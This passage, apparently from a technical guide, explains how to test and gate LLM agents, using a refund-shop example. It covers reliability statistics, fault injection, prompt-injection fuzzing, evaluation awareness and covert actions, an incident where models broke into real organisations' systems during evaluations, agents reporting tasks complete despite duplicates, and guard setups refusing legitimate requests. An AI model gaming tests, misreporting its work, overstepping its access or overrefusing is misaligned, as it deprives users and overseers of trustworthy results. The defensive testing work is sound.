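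Yu recommends replaying successful runs through the rules before putting the rules into use, to see whether they forbid anything the task required. The refund shop could do the same with last month's sessions. If R5 flags a refund that staff agree was correct, perhaps because the customer had also paid for return postage, the owner of R5 should change the rule. If the refund was wrong, the developers should change the agent. After either correction, the shop should rerun the checker on all stored traces, because a rule relaxed for one case may miss violations in others.

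A correction to the agent may stop working when its model is changed, because different models tend to make different mistakes. An instruction that stops one model from paying early, for example, might do nothing for the next. In the AgentPex traces, only o4-mini skipped a required identity check, which it did seven times, and Claude committed nearly all the formatting violations. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5's most common fault was to break the policy in its actions, Kimi's was to misstate the policy, and Mistral's was to report false data.

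## How many test runs are enough

A single rerun of order 1187 can easily miss an occasional fault, so if the developers change the refund agent's instructions to stop it paying early, they have to decide how many runs would show that the change worked.

### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds in one attempt at a task, where success means reaching the right final state without breaking a rule. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and all succeed with probability pᵏ. This gives two measures:

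pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds

pass^k = pᵏ, the probability that every attempt succeeds

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent run, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds (pass@8) is almost 100%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 43%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. A shop can't discard bad refunds this way once an agent has issued them. *τ-bench* (2024) proposed pass^k for customer service and similar work, where an agent has to be right every time.

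Paduraru and colleagues' Success@k is a lenient measure because it counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds. An agent that handles a refund correctly only 30% of the time has a Success@8 of 94%. Developers can use the measure to find out whether an agent is capable of a task at all, but not to support a claim that it is reliable.

In practice p is unknown, and developers estimate both measures from n runs with c successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard estimator for pass^k, which is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

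C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight of them, and 9 of those leave out the failed run. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 20%. Raising the observed 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average. The estimator also requires that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If the refund from the first run stays in the database, the second run is a different task.

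Benchmarks average pass^k over many tasks, so two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. One that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the shop can find the kind of order it gets wrong and send those orders to a person.

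### How consistent current agents are

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt, but only 25% in every one of eight attempts. Newer models solve more tasks, but measurements from 2026 still show a gap between solving a task once and solving it every time.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. The last figure would have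 been about 0.5% if every task had been equally hard for the agent, so it must have solved some tasks much more reliably than others. All three models in the study were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. They score consistency on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four of five succeed. Average scores were low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Such variation could lead the refund shop's agent to break R1, which is a rule about order.

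Most of the models handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording of the request. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The tests covered 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks. They excluded another 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests models from this autumn on multi-stage analytical tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, and 31% all three times. On another group, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved each task either all three times or not at all. Consistency therefore depends on the type of task as well as the model.

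### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent breaks R1 with unknown probability q per run. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for q:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above this bound, fewer than one in twenty sets of n runs would be free of failures, which is what "95% confidence" means here. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

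| Clean independent runs | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The head of customer service, who accepts one missed confirmation in a hundred, needs 299 test runs with no misses. If he wants to allow one miss in the test, he needs 473 runs.

Song recommends three to five attempts per test case and requires every attempt to pass for safety rules. This finds faults that affect many cases, because they have many chances to appear, but it is a weak test of any single case. If the agent pays early in 10% of runs on one unusual kind of order, five attempts on that order will all pass 59% of the time.

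The calculation is also valid only if the developers fix the number of runs beforehand and report the result whatever it is. Suppose the true violation rate is 1%, and after each failed test they make a small change that does not help and start a new batch of 300 runs. Each batch has about a 5% chance of showing no violations, so over ten batches the chance that at least one shows none is about 40%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, and adding runs where results vary or mistakes would do more harm.

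Only runs in which the agent could have broken the rule should count towards n. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) checked 456 recorded telecom runs against a rule that forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after seeing that the line's contract has ended. The agent broke the rule in 30 runs, which is 7% of the total but 94% of the 32 runs where the rule applied.

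A run counts as clean when the checker finds no violation, but the checker can miss some. If a model judge finds only 70% of violations, 300 runs without an alarm support an upper bound of about 1.4% on the violation rate, instead of the 1% they would support if the judge missed nothing.

### Why repeats of one task count for less

Suppose the developers have 60 test orders and run each five times, and all 300 runs are clean. The five runs on order 1187 have the same customer, amount and policy clause. If that combination is easy for the agent, all five will probably be clean, so they provide less evidence about other orders than runs on five different orders would.

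Huang corrects for this by treating tasks, not runs, as the independent units. His 456 runs came from 114 tasks with four attempts each. For a rule that the agent never broke, the bound based on 114 tasks is 2.6%. Counting all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66%, which is too low. The same correction raises the shop's bound from 1% to 4.9%. This bound also holds for single runs, because the chance that at least one of five attempts at an order fails is at least as high as the chance that a single attempt fails.

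A less severe correction uses the correlation ρ between runs of the same task. With m runs per task, the effective number of independent runs is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the shop's 300 runs count as 100 independent runs, and the bound is about 3%. If ρ is 1, they count as 60, the same as under Huang's correction. A record with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is 1 unless earlier tests provide a better figure.

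To support a claim about orders in general, the shop would do better to run 300 different orders once each. Repeats are useful for finding tasks on which the agent is inconsistent, and for supporting a claim about one particular task. For example, 300 clean runs on order 1187 would support a claim that the failure rate on that order is at most 1%, but not a claim about any other order.

### Comparing an old version with a new one

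Say the developers rewrite the agent's instructions and run the old and new versions once each on the same 200 orders.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 172 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 8 |

The old version passes 180 orders (90%) and the new one 184 (92%). Only the 20 orders with different results help decide which version is better. Song recommends McNemar's test for such paired results. It treats each of the 20 orders as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8. That would happen about half the time, so the result is no evidence of an improvement.

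Paduraru and colleagues define the regression rate as the share of tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails. Here it is 8 out of 180, or 4.4%. They do not specify how many runs decide whether a version passes a task, and the rate is hard to interpret if each version runs only once. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every order would show a regression rate of about 10% when compared with itself. The developers should therefore run the old version twice and use the regression rate between those two runs as a baseline.

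They should also compare the versions rule by rule. Suppose all 20 of the old version's failures were missed confirmations, which break R3. The new version fixes 12 of them but pays early on 8 other orders, which breaks R1. The split on R3 is 12 to 0 in favour of the new version, and a fair coin would be that uneven about 0.05% of the time. The split on R1 is 8 to 0 against it, which would happen about 0.8% of the time. These are two real changes in opposite directions, and they almost cancel out in the overall score. The finance manager can reject the new version without a significance test, since one early payment proves that it can break R1.

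To find out which orders have become worse, the developers have to repeat them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies paired tests to repeated runs, because an average pass^k can hide a decline on individual tasks. Suppose the old version passes one order in 10 of 10 fresh runs and the new version passes it in 3 of 10. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do this badly about 0.15% of the time. This result is convincing if the developers retested only the eight suspicious orders, because a standard correction for eight tests requires the strongest result to have a probability below 0.6%. If they had retested all 200 orders, the limit would be 0.025%, and the same result would not be enough.

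Smaller changes take more runs to detect. Under the formula for unpaired runs in *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% requires about 215 runs of each version, while a fall from 90% to 88% requires about 4,200. Pairing the runs reduces these numbers if both versions tend to fail on the same orders.

### Getting by with fewer runs

Developers can save runs by using a method designed to let them stop as soon as the answer is clear. Bhardwaj, who also wrote *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. The test keeps a running score, starting at zero. Each success lowers the score by 0.12, and each failure raises it by 0.69. The agent passes if the score reaches −2.25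 and fails if it reaches 2.89.

An agent with no failures therefore passes after 20 runs, and each failure takes about six further successes to offset. The limits are set so that an agent with a 90% success rate fails the test about 5% of the time, and one with an 80% success rate passes about 10% of the time. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 100 runs. The sequential test needs about 54 on average by Bhardwaj's formulas, whether the agent's success rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%, although his worked example gives 52 and 34. A pass means the success rate is unlikely to be as low as 80%, but it does not establish that the rate is 90%.

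*AgentAssay* also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when the confidence interval includes the required rate. If the shop requires an 85% success rate and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

Bhardwaj claims that two other techniques save more runs. The first compares summaries of whole traces, such as which tools the agent used, instead of pass or fail results. It can detect a change in behaviour with few runs, but someone still has to decide whether the change is for the worse. The second checks stored traces, so it needs no new runs, but it helps only when a rule has changed, not when the agent has.

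Confidence sequences let an evaluator check the results after every run. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only if the number of runs is fixed in advance, whereas a confidence sequence gives an interval after each run, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines such sequences with predictions from earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask next. *CELEUS* (2026) also selects the most informative examples, and its intervals remain valid if testing stops early. Both papers cover language models answering benchmark questions, but agent runs cost more and vary in more ways.

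### Failures too rare to find by testing

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing for software whose failure could kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered rates of around one failure per billion hours, a level familiar from aviation. By the bound above, demonstrating such a rate takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected the shortcut of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because different programs can fail on the same inputs, and showing that they do so rarely enough would take as much testing.

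In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that if nothing is known about a program beforehand and it runs for t hours without failing, its chance of surviving another t hours is only about one half. Similarly, if we start by assuming that every violation rate is equally likely for the refund agent, 300 clean runs give about a 50% chance that the next 300 will also be clean. They also examined experience with similar products, the quality of the development process and formal proof, and found that none could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

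The shop's needs are more modest, but it faces the same problem. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars. At that price, the 30,000 runs needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost 150,000 to 450,000 dollars. Each run of a simple refund would cost much less, but strictly speaking, the shop must restart the count after every update to the model or the policy.

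Rare-event estimation reduces the number of runs needed to measure an unlikely failure by dividing the failure into stages. A double refund, for example, requires the provider's reply to get lost, the agent to try again, and the payment tool to fail to recognise the repeated request. Testers estimate the probability of each stage given the one before, starting new runs from the states reached by the runs that got furthest. They then multiply these probabilities. If each of five stages has a probability of 1 in 10, the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate that measuring such a rate needs about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for ordinary sampling at 10% relative error.

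The method needs a score that ranks runs by how close they came to failure. SCARCE learns this score from labelled examples of failures and normal cases, so it cannot be used for a type of failure that nobody has seen. Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on image recognition and on the internal data of a safety classifier for chatbots, not on agents that call tools.

Its statistical guarantee also gives only a lower bound on the true failure rate, but the finance manager needs an upper bound to support a safety claim. The guarantee limits how far the estimate can exceed the true rate, so an estimate of 1 in 100,000 implies with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 1 in 2 million. Huang, who also worked on SCARCE, makes this objection and adds that the method cannot be applied to recorded runs, because testers have to restart the system from intermediate states. Rare-event estimation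 can greatly reduce the testing needed to study a known route to failure, but it does not overturn the 1993 argument, which also covers failures by routes that nobody has thought of.

### When real customers differ from the test

All these bounds apply only to the mix of tasks the tests were drawn from. Suppose the agent breaks R1 in 0.1% of ordinary claims and 5% of claims for damaged goods. If damaged goods make up 2% of the tests, the overall rate is about 0.2%. If they make up 10% of real claims, the rate triples to about 0.6%, even though the agent has not changed.

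More test runs cannot make up for a type of request that is missing from the tests. If 10% of real claims are of a type the developers never tested, 300 runs without a violation on the other types only put an upper limit of about 11% on the overall violation rate, because the agent might fail on every untested claim. More runs on the same types would never bring that limit below 10%.

Repeating benchmark tasks does not widen the mix of tasks. In *τ-bench*, every attempt at a task uses the same simulated-customer instructions and database, and only the wording of the conversation varies. Huang points out that published collections of traces do not by themselves define how often each kind of task occurs in a deployment, so a bound computed from them does not directly apply to a particular shop.

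The shop can do better by sampling its test orders from recent sessions, measuring each type of claim separately, and weighting the results by how common each type is. Rare but expensive types need extra runs, since a random sample of 300 claims would include only about three of a type that makes up 1% of the total. The weights also go out of date, because a new product, a holiday season or a rumour that the agent readily refunds damaged goods can change what customers ask for within days.

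## Testing with faults and hostile inputs

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause failures, such as losing the payment provider's reply. They do this because the shop could run thousands of ordinary orders without that failure occurring, and so would not learn how its agent handles it.

### Faults and where they strike

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering to Netflix, whose "Simian Army" tools broke parts of its live service to check that the rest kept working. Engineers choose a measure of normal operation, such as the share of orders that complete, then cause a failure and check whether the measure stays normal. The shop should not experiment on live payments, so it would connect a copy of its agent to simulated tools. A component between the copy and the tools passes most calls through unchanged and interferes with a few selected ones.

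Paduraru and colleagues inject faults into outside services, retrieved documents and shared memory. For the refund agent, these could include the following.

| Fault | Example | Rule at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The provider pays, but its reply never arrives | R5 |
| Partial data | The order record omits an earlier refund | R5 |
| Stale data | check_policy returns an approval that staff have withdrawn | R1 |
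| Corrupted field | The amount paid arrives as 4,200 dollars instead of 42 | R2, R5 |
| Damaged memory | A note from another session says the refund already has approval | R1 |

How long a fault lasts also matters. A retry can overcome a brief outage, but an agent that keeps retrying a permanently broken tool never finishes. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) looks for a realistic mixture of faults by classifying 57,240 discussion threads about tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. Of the 13,824 usable failures, 71% produced an explicit error, 19% returned wrong or malformed data without an error, and 10% involved delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent. People mostly report problems that persist, so the paper treats this mixture as a stress test, not an estimate of what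 happens in daily use.

They then ran 1,350 trials with two open-weight models, three agent frameworks and 25 tasks. A model judge scored task completion out of 10, and faults reduced the average score from 8.08 to 3.23. The agents still finished 88 to 97% of the runs with faults, depending on the model and framework, so a monitor that counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

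The fall in the score overstates how badly the agents behaved. About two-thirds of the fault mixture is permanent, explicit errors, and an agent that reports a broken tool and stops will complete less of its task. Under a contract like Song's, stopping may be what it should do. Testers need a criterion other than task completion to distinguish a sensible stop from a failure.

### A refund that times out after the money has moved

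Containment provides that criterion. Paduraru and colleagues state its time limits formally. For every fault at step t,

the system detects it at some step t′, where t ≤ t′ ≤ t + w, and

takes corrective action at some step t″, where t′ ≤ t″ ≤ t′ + w′.

The final result must also satisfy every contract. The shop might allow one step for detection (w = 1) and three for the response (w′ = 3).

Suppose the agent looks up order 1187, obtains approval and calls issue_refund at step 4. The simulated provider pays the 42 dollars, but the test discards its reply, so the agent receives a timeout. The agent would see the same timeout if the request had never reached the provider, so the test should cover both cases. The agent could retry the request with an idempotency key, a reference that lets the provider recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

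| Agent's response | If the money has moved | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a new payment request | The customer gets 84 dollars, which breaks R5 | The customer gets 42 dollars |
| Tells the customer that the refund succeeded | The statement happens to be true | The customer gets nothing, which breaks R4 |
| Repeats the request with the same key | The customer keeps 42 dollars | The customer gets 42 dollars |
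| Hands the case to a person | A person can confirm the payment | A person can make the payment |

The first response meets both time limits because the agent detects the timeout and retries immediately. Only the final condition can reveal the double payment, and only if the checker reads the simulated provider's ledger as well as the agent's trace.

The last response exposes a flaw in R3. The shop's formal version of the rule requires a confirmation after every call to issue_refund, so an agent breaks it even by carefully handing an uncertain payment over to a person. The head of customer service should change R3 to also accept a message that a person is checking the payment.

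### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services in 25,930 runs and compared each result with a ledger of what the services had done. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing, the agent sent a second request, and then the first one took effect. Rates for individual models ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Across all the models, the agent reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

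Checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose one refund request has been lost and another will take effect in ten minutes. Until then, every check gives the same result for both. An agent that resends the lost request after five minutes will also resend the delayed one and pay twice, but an agent that never resends leaves the first customer without a refund. Li proves this in general and identifies two solutions, which are a known maximum delay, after which a check is conclusive, or an idempotency key. Offering a key for every action that was unsafe to repeat reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate.

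The refund agent has no tool for looking up payments, and adding one could lead it to duplicate more refunds. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to check, but 28% of those they could check immediately. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a person. Software that silently retried failed calls cut the share of runs in which each action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. These figures come largely from actions such as emails, tickets and social media posts. Calls to the simulated refund tool were safe to repeat, so the shop must find out whether the same is true of its own provider's tool.

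A key prevents a second payment, but the shop still cannot tell whether the first one went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed the software around an agent just after an action had taken effect. With keys and a durable record of actions, the software produced no duplicates, but without a later comparison with the outside system, in all 100 known cases it could not establish whether the action had happened. Adding the comparison resolved all 100. With all the safeguards, the software ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. Xu reused 96 recorded model replies, so the experiment tested the surrounding software, not the model's judgement.

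An agent that guesses can also get the right outcome by luck. If it sends a new payment request after a timeout and the first request happens to have failed, the customer gets the right amount. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore replays each decision in every situation consistent with what the agent knew. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Luna received a valid key and saw a mention of a second, invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the other was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The tests covered four tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, but they show that a stray line in a tool's output can strongly affect a model's decisions.

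### Searching for the cheapest failure

Testers cannot try every combination of faults. With 20 possible changes at each of five steps, there are 100 single changes, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Paduraru and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest violation, and calculate the cost of each combination as

c₁ × (tokens changed) + c₂ × (faults triggered) + c₃ × (size of the change to a reply),

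where the testers choose the weights c₁, c₂ and c₃, and a budget limits the total. Suppose the shop has added idempotency keys and charges 0.1 per token, 2 per fault and 2 per altered field, with a budget of 5. A search might produce these invented results.

| Change | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add 12 tokens of urgency to the customer's request | 1.2 | No violation |
| Delay the reply from check_policy by 20 seconds | 2 | No violation |
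| Discard the reply from issue_refund | 2 | No violation |
| Add the urgency and delay check_policy | 3.2 | The agent pays before approval and breaks R1 |
| Delay check_policy and discard the order record | 4 | The session ends without payment or handover and breaks R4 |
| Alter two fields in the order record | 6 | Over budget, so not tried |

The fourth row shows the failure that takes the least change to trigger, and it appears only when both of its changes are combined. A random search might find it eventually. Beam search extends only the most promising combinations at each stage. An adaptive search chooses each new change based on how the agent responded to the last one.

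The agent's randomness can make the results of all these methods misleading. If the agent breaks R1 in 1% of ordinary runs, 300 trials of harmless changes have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Testers should therefore repeat a suspected failure many times, with and without the changes, and compare the rates.

The cost measures how far the testers disturbed the system, not how likely the disturbance is. A discarded reply has a cost of 2 whether it happens daily or once a year. If a search finds no failure within its budget, a low-cost failure may still exist unless the search tried every combination.

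### Turning a find into a regression test

A regression test checks that an old failure has not returned. For the failure in the fourth row, the shop would store the urgent request, the initial state of the order database, the delay and the rule the agent broke. It should attach the delay to "the first call to check_policy" rather than to step 3, because a later version of the agent may make its calls in a different order. Li attaches faults to calls in this way so that different models face the same fault.

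The number of repetitions needed depends on how often the old agent failed. If it broke R1 in 60% of runs with the delay, ten clean runs are strong evidence that something has changed, because the old agent would produce them only about 0.01% of the time. If it broke R1 in 10% of runs, the shop needs 29 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%.

A repair may also fit the stored case too closely. Developers could tell the agent to ignore the exact urgent phrase, which would pass the test without making the agent wait for approval. The shop should hide some variants of the request and the delay from the developers and test the agent on those too.

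### Hostile text in tool results

Some of the text a refund agent reads comes from people who may want to manipulate it, for example through a complaint form. To test for this, the shop would place hostile text in simulated tool results and measure whether the agent keeps its contracts and whether it still completes the customer's legitimate request. The second measure detects an agent that abandons every order with an odd comment.

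Automated tools can generate many such inputs. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes one that records the sequence of tools the agent calls and uses it to choose which inputs to vary next, which gives the search some guidance before any violation has occurred. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) reports 365 distinct vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agent applications. About 83% required several tools in combination, so tests of single tools would have missed most of them.

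These figures count weaknesses that researchers found by searching for them, so they do not give the probability that an attack on the shop would succeed. The statistical bounds from repeated runs do not apply to attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Passing a test against a fixed collection of hostile texts shows only that the agent withstood those texts, and the shop should expect to update the collection.

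### When a model recognises a test

All these results could mislead the shop if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". A customer named "Test User" or a provider that fails on every order could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The model may have recognised the test in other transcripts without mentioning it. The paper also cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator, on training models not to act covertly. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the test.

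Models' ability to recognise evaluations is also hard to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The choice of model used to generate the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in the results and could change the ranking of the tested models. Questions that worked well on one model could give near-chance results on another. A low score may therefore result from a question that doesn't suit the model, even if the model can recognise evaluations.

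Studies disagree on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed the rate of covert actions, and another that found at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. In a third, strengthening or weakening awareness inside the model changed safety-related behaviour, but the direction varied between models. The shop cannot derive a correction factor for its refund tests from these findings.

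It can at least remove obvious clues by basing test orders on past sessions and, in some runs, making faults only as frequent as they are in real use. It can also compare violation rates in testing with those in supervised live operation on similar orders. If the agent pays early more often in live operation, it may have recognised the tests, or the two sets of orders may still differ in some way.

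### What a test environment must itself be shown to do

A test must not affect anyone outside it, because an agent's actions can have real effects even when the evaluators intend only a test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. Earlier in July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another cybersecurity evaluation.

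For the shop, the equivalent accident would be a simulated session that pays real refunds. The test system should therefore hold no live payment credentials and have no network route to the live provider. Before each series of tests, someone who did not build the system should try a harmless outside connection and confirm that it fails. Afterwards, the shop should search the provider's live ledger for any payment that matches a test order. A log from inside the test system is weaker evidence because it may omit a connection that nobody expected.

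The shop also needs evidence that each fault actually occurred. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 12% of the runs assigned to the fault condition contained no fault, often because the agent had called no tool. Without these runs, the score fell by 67% instead of 60%. Xu could not verify 500 lost or delayed replies on each of two computers and had to run another experiment with better records. One remedy is to mark each fault in the trace, as the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) does. The checker can use those marks, but the agent must not see them.

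The fault injector itself may also distort the results. To check for this, Iannillo and colleagues ran their tasks without the injector, then with it connected but passing everything through. They found no statistically significant difference. The shop could run the same check on ordinary orders before attributing any failure to an injected fault.

Finally, the simulated services must behave like the real ones wherever a difference could change a test's result. If the simulated provider recognises repeated requests and the real one does not, the agent can pass every timeout test and still refund customers twice. The shop could send identical requests, including a repeated refund, to its simulator and the provider's test service, and compare the responses. It would need to repeat the comparison whenever the provider changes its interface.

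## Checking actions before they take effect

Testing may reveal that the refund agent sometimes pays before approval, but finding the fault does not prevent it on the next customer's order. A gate can block an unapproved payment even if the developers never find out why the agent attempts it.

### How a gate handles a call

The gate acts between the model's request for a call and the moment the program runs it.

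1. The model proposes a call, such as issue_refund for order 1187 and 42 dollars.
2. The permission check establishes whether this agent may use that tool with those arguments at all.
3. The rule check adds the call provisionally to the trace so far and tests the contracts on the result.
4. The gate allows the call, changes it, blocks it or asks a person.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives a reason for having both checks. An agent may have permission to pay refunds up to a limit, while a particular refund within that limit still needs a manager's decision or the customer's consent. The paper's design combines the agent's permissions with the owner's rules and a description of what the action changes, and applies the strictest verdict. A person's approval can satisfy a rule that requires review, but it cannot widen the agent's permissions. If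 a 150-dollar refund was over the agent's limit, the agent could not pay it even with the finance manager's approval, and she would have to pay it herself.

Suppose the shop installs a gate and adds earlier refunds to the order record so the gate can check R5. The run on order 1187 could then go as follows.

| Proposed action | Permission check | Rule check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order, 1187 | Passes | No rule applies | Runs and returns 42 dollars paid, no earlier refunds |
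| issue_refund, 1187, 42 dollars | Passes | Breaks R1 | Blocked; the gate tells the agent to call check_policy first |
| check_policy, 1187, 42 dollars | Passes | No rule applies | Runs and records an approval |
| issue_refund, 1187, 42 dollars | Passes | Keeps R1, R2 and R5 | Runs and pays the customer |
| Confirmation to the customer | Passes | Fulfils R3 | Sent |

The run recovers because ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' contract checker, gives the agent the name of the broken contract, a short explanation and, where possible, the next action required. It also removes the blocked call from the trace it uses for checking. Otherwise the automaton for R1 would stay in its "broken" state and reject the legitimate refund too. The recorder should still keep the attempt, because the developers need to know how often the agent tries to pay early.

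Changing a call can cause new problems. For example, if the gate cuts a 90-dollar refund to the approved 42 dollars, the agent may still tell the customer to expect 90, so the gate has to report the new amount to the agent. Adding an idempotency key to a payment doesn't cause this problem, because the customer doesn't notice the change.

### Why a gate cannot enforce R3

Once a refund has gone out, no later call breaks R3, because the agent could always send the confirmation next. The gate therefore has no call to block, and even if it refused every call except the confirmation, the agent could stop without sending it.

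ContrAgent therefore uses reminders. At the end of the session, it lists any unmet obligations and prompts the agent to meet them. If a rule requires a particular tool as the next action, ContrAgent immediately prompts the agent to use that tool and rejects anything else. The agent may still ignore the prompt.

The code behind issue_refund can send a standard confirmation whenever a payment succeeds, so the shop does not have to depend on the agent to send one. For R4, which requires the agent to pay every approved refund or hand it to a person, a timer could pass unpaid approvals to staff. A gate does not help with R4 and can make it harder to meet. If the gate wrongly blocks an approved refund, for example, the customer gets nothing until someone steps in.

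### How well ContrAgent worked

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks in each of seven customer service domains. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Setup | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | None |
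| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model as guard | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The prompt and the guard model were safe largely because they refused legitimate requests. With the policy in the prompt, success fell from 87% on tasks with one or two rules to 18% on tasks with ten or more. ContrAgent's success stayed at 77% or above regardless of the number of rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may follow a written policy better.

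The difference was clearer with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Safety dropped to 45% with the policy in the prompt but remained at 98% with ContrAgent. Success under ContrAgent still fell to 68%, because a gate can block a weak agent's wrong actions without making it able to complete the task. In the healthcare domain, success fell from 90% to 83% because Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did not try again after a block, although it was free to.

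The 98% safety figure also depends on how well the contracts cover the violations that occur. Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the benchmark's own procedures, which are more explicit than most shop policies. When they replayed 95 recorded unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same contracts caught only 55%. Those runs may have contained harder cases, but the result is a reason not to expect 98% from new contracts.

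In an experiment on hostile text in tool results, they replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models and worked out which calls ContrAgent would have blocked. It rejected a call with outside effects if the call's target, such as a payee, came from a tool result, was not named by the user and was not on the task's list of legitimate targets. This would have cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%.

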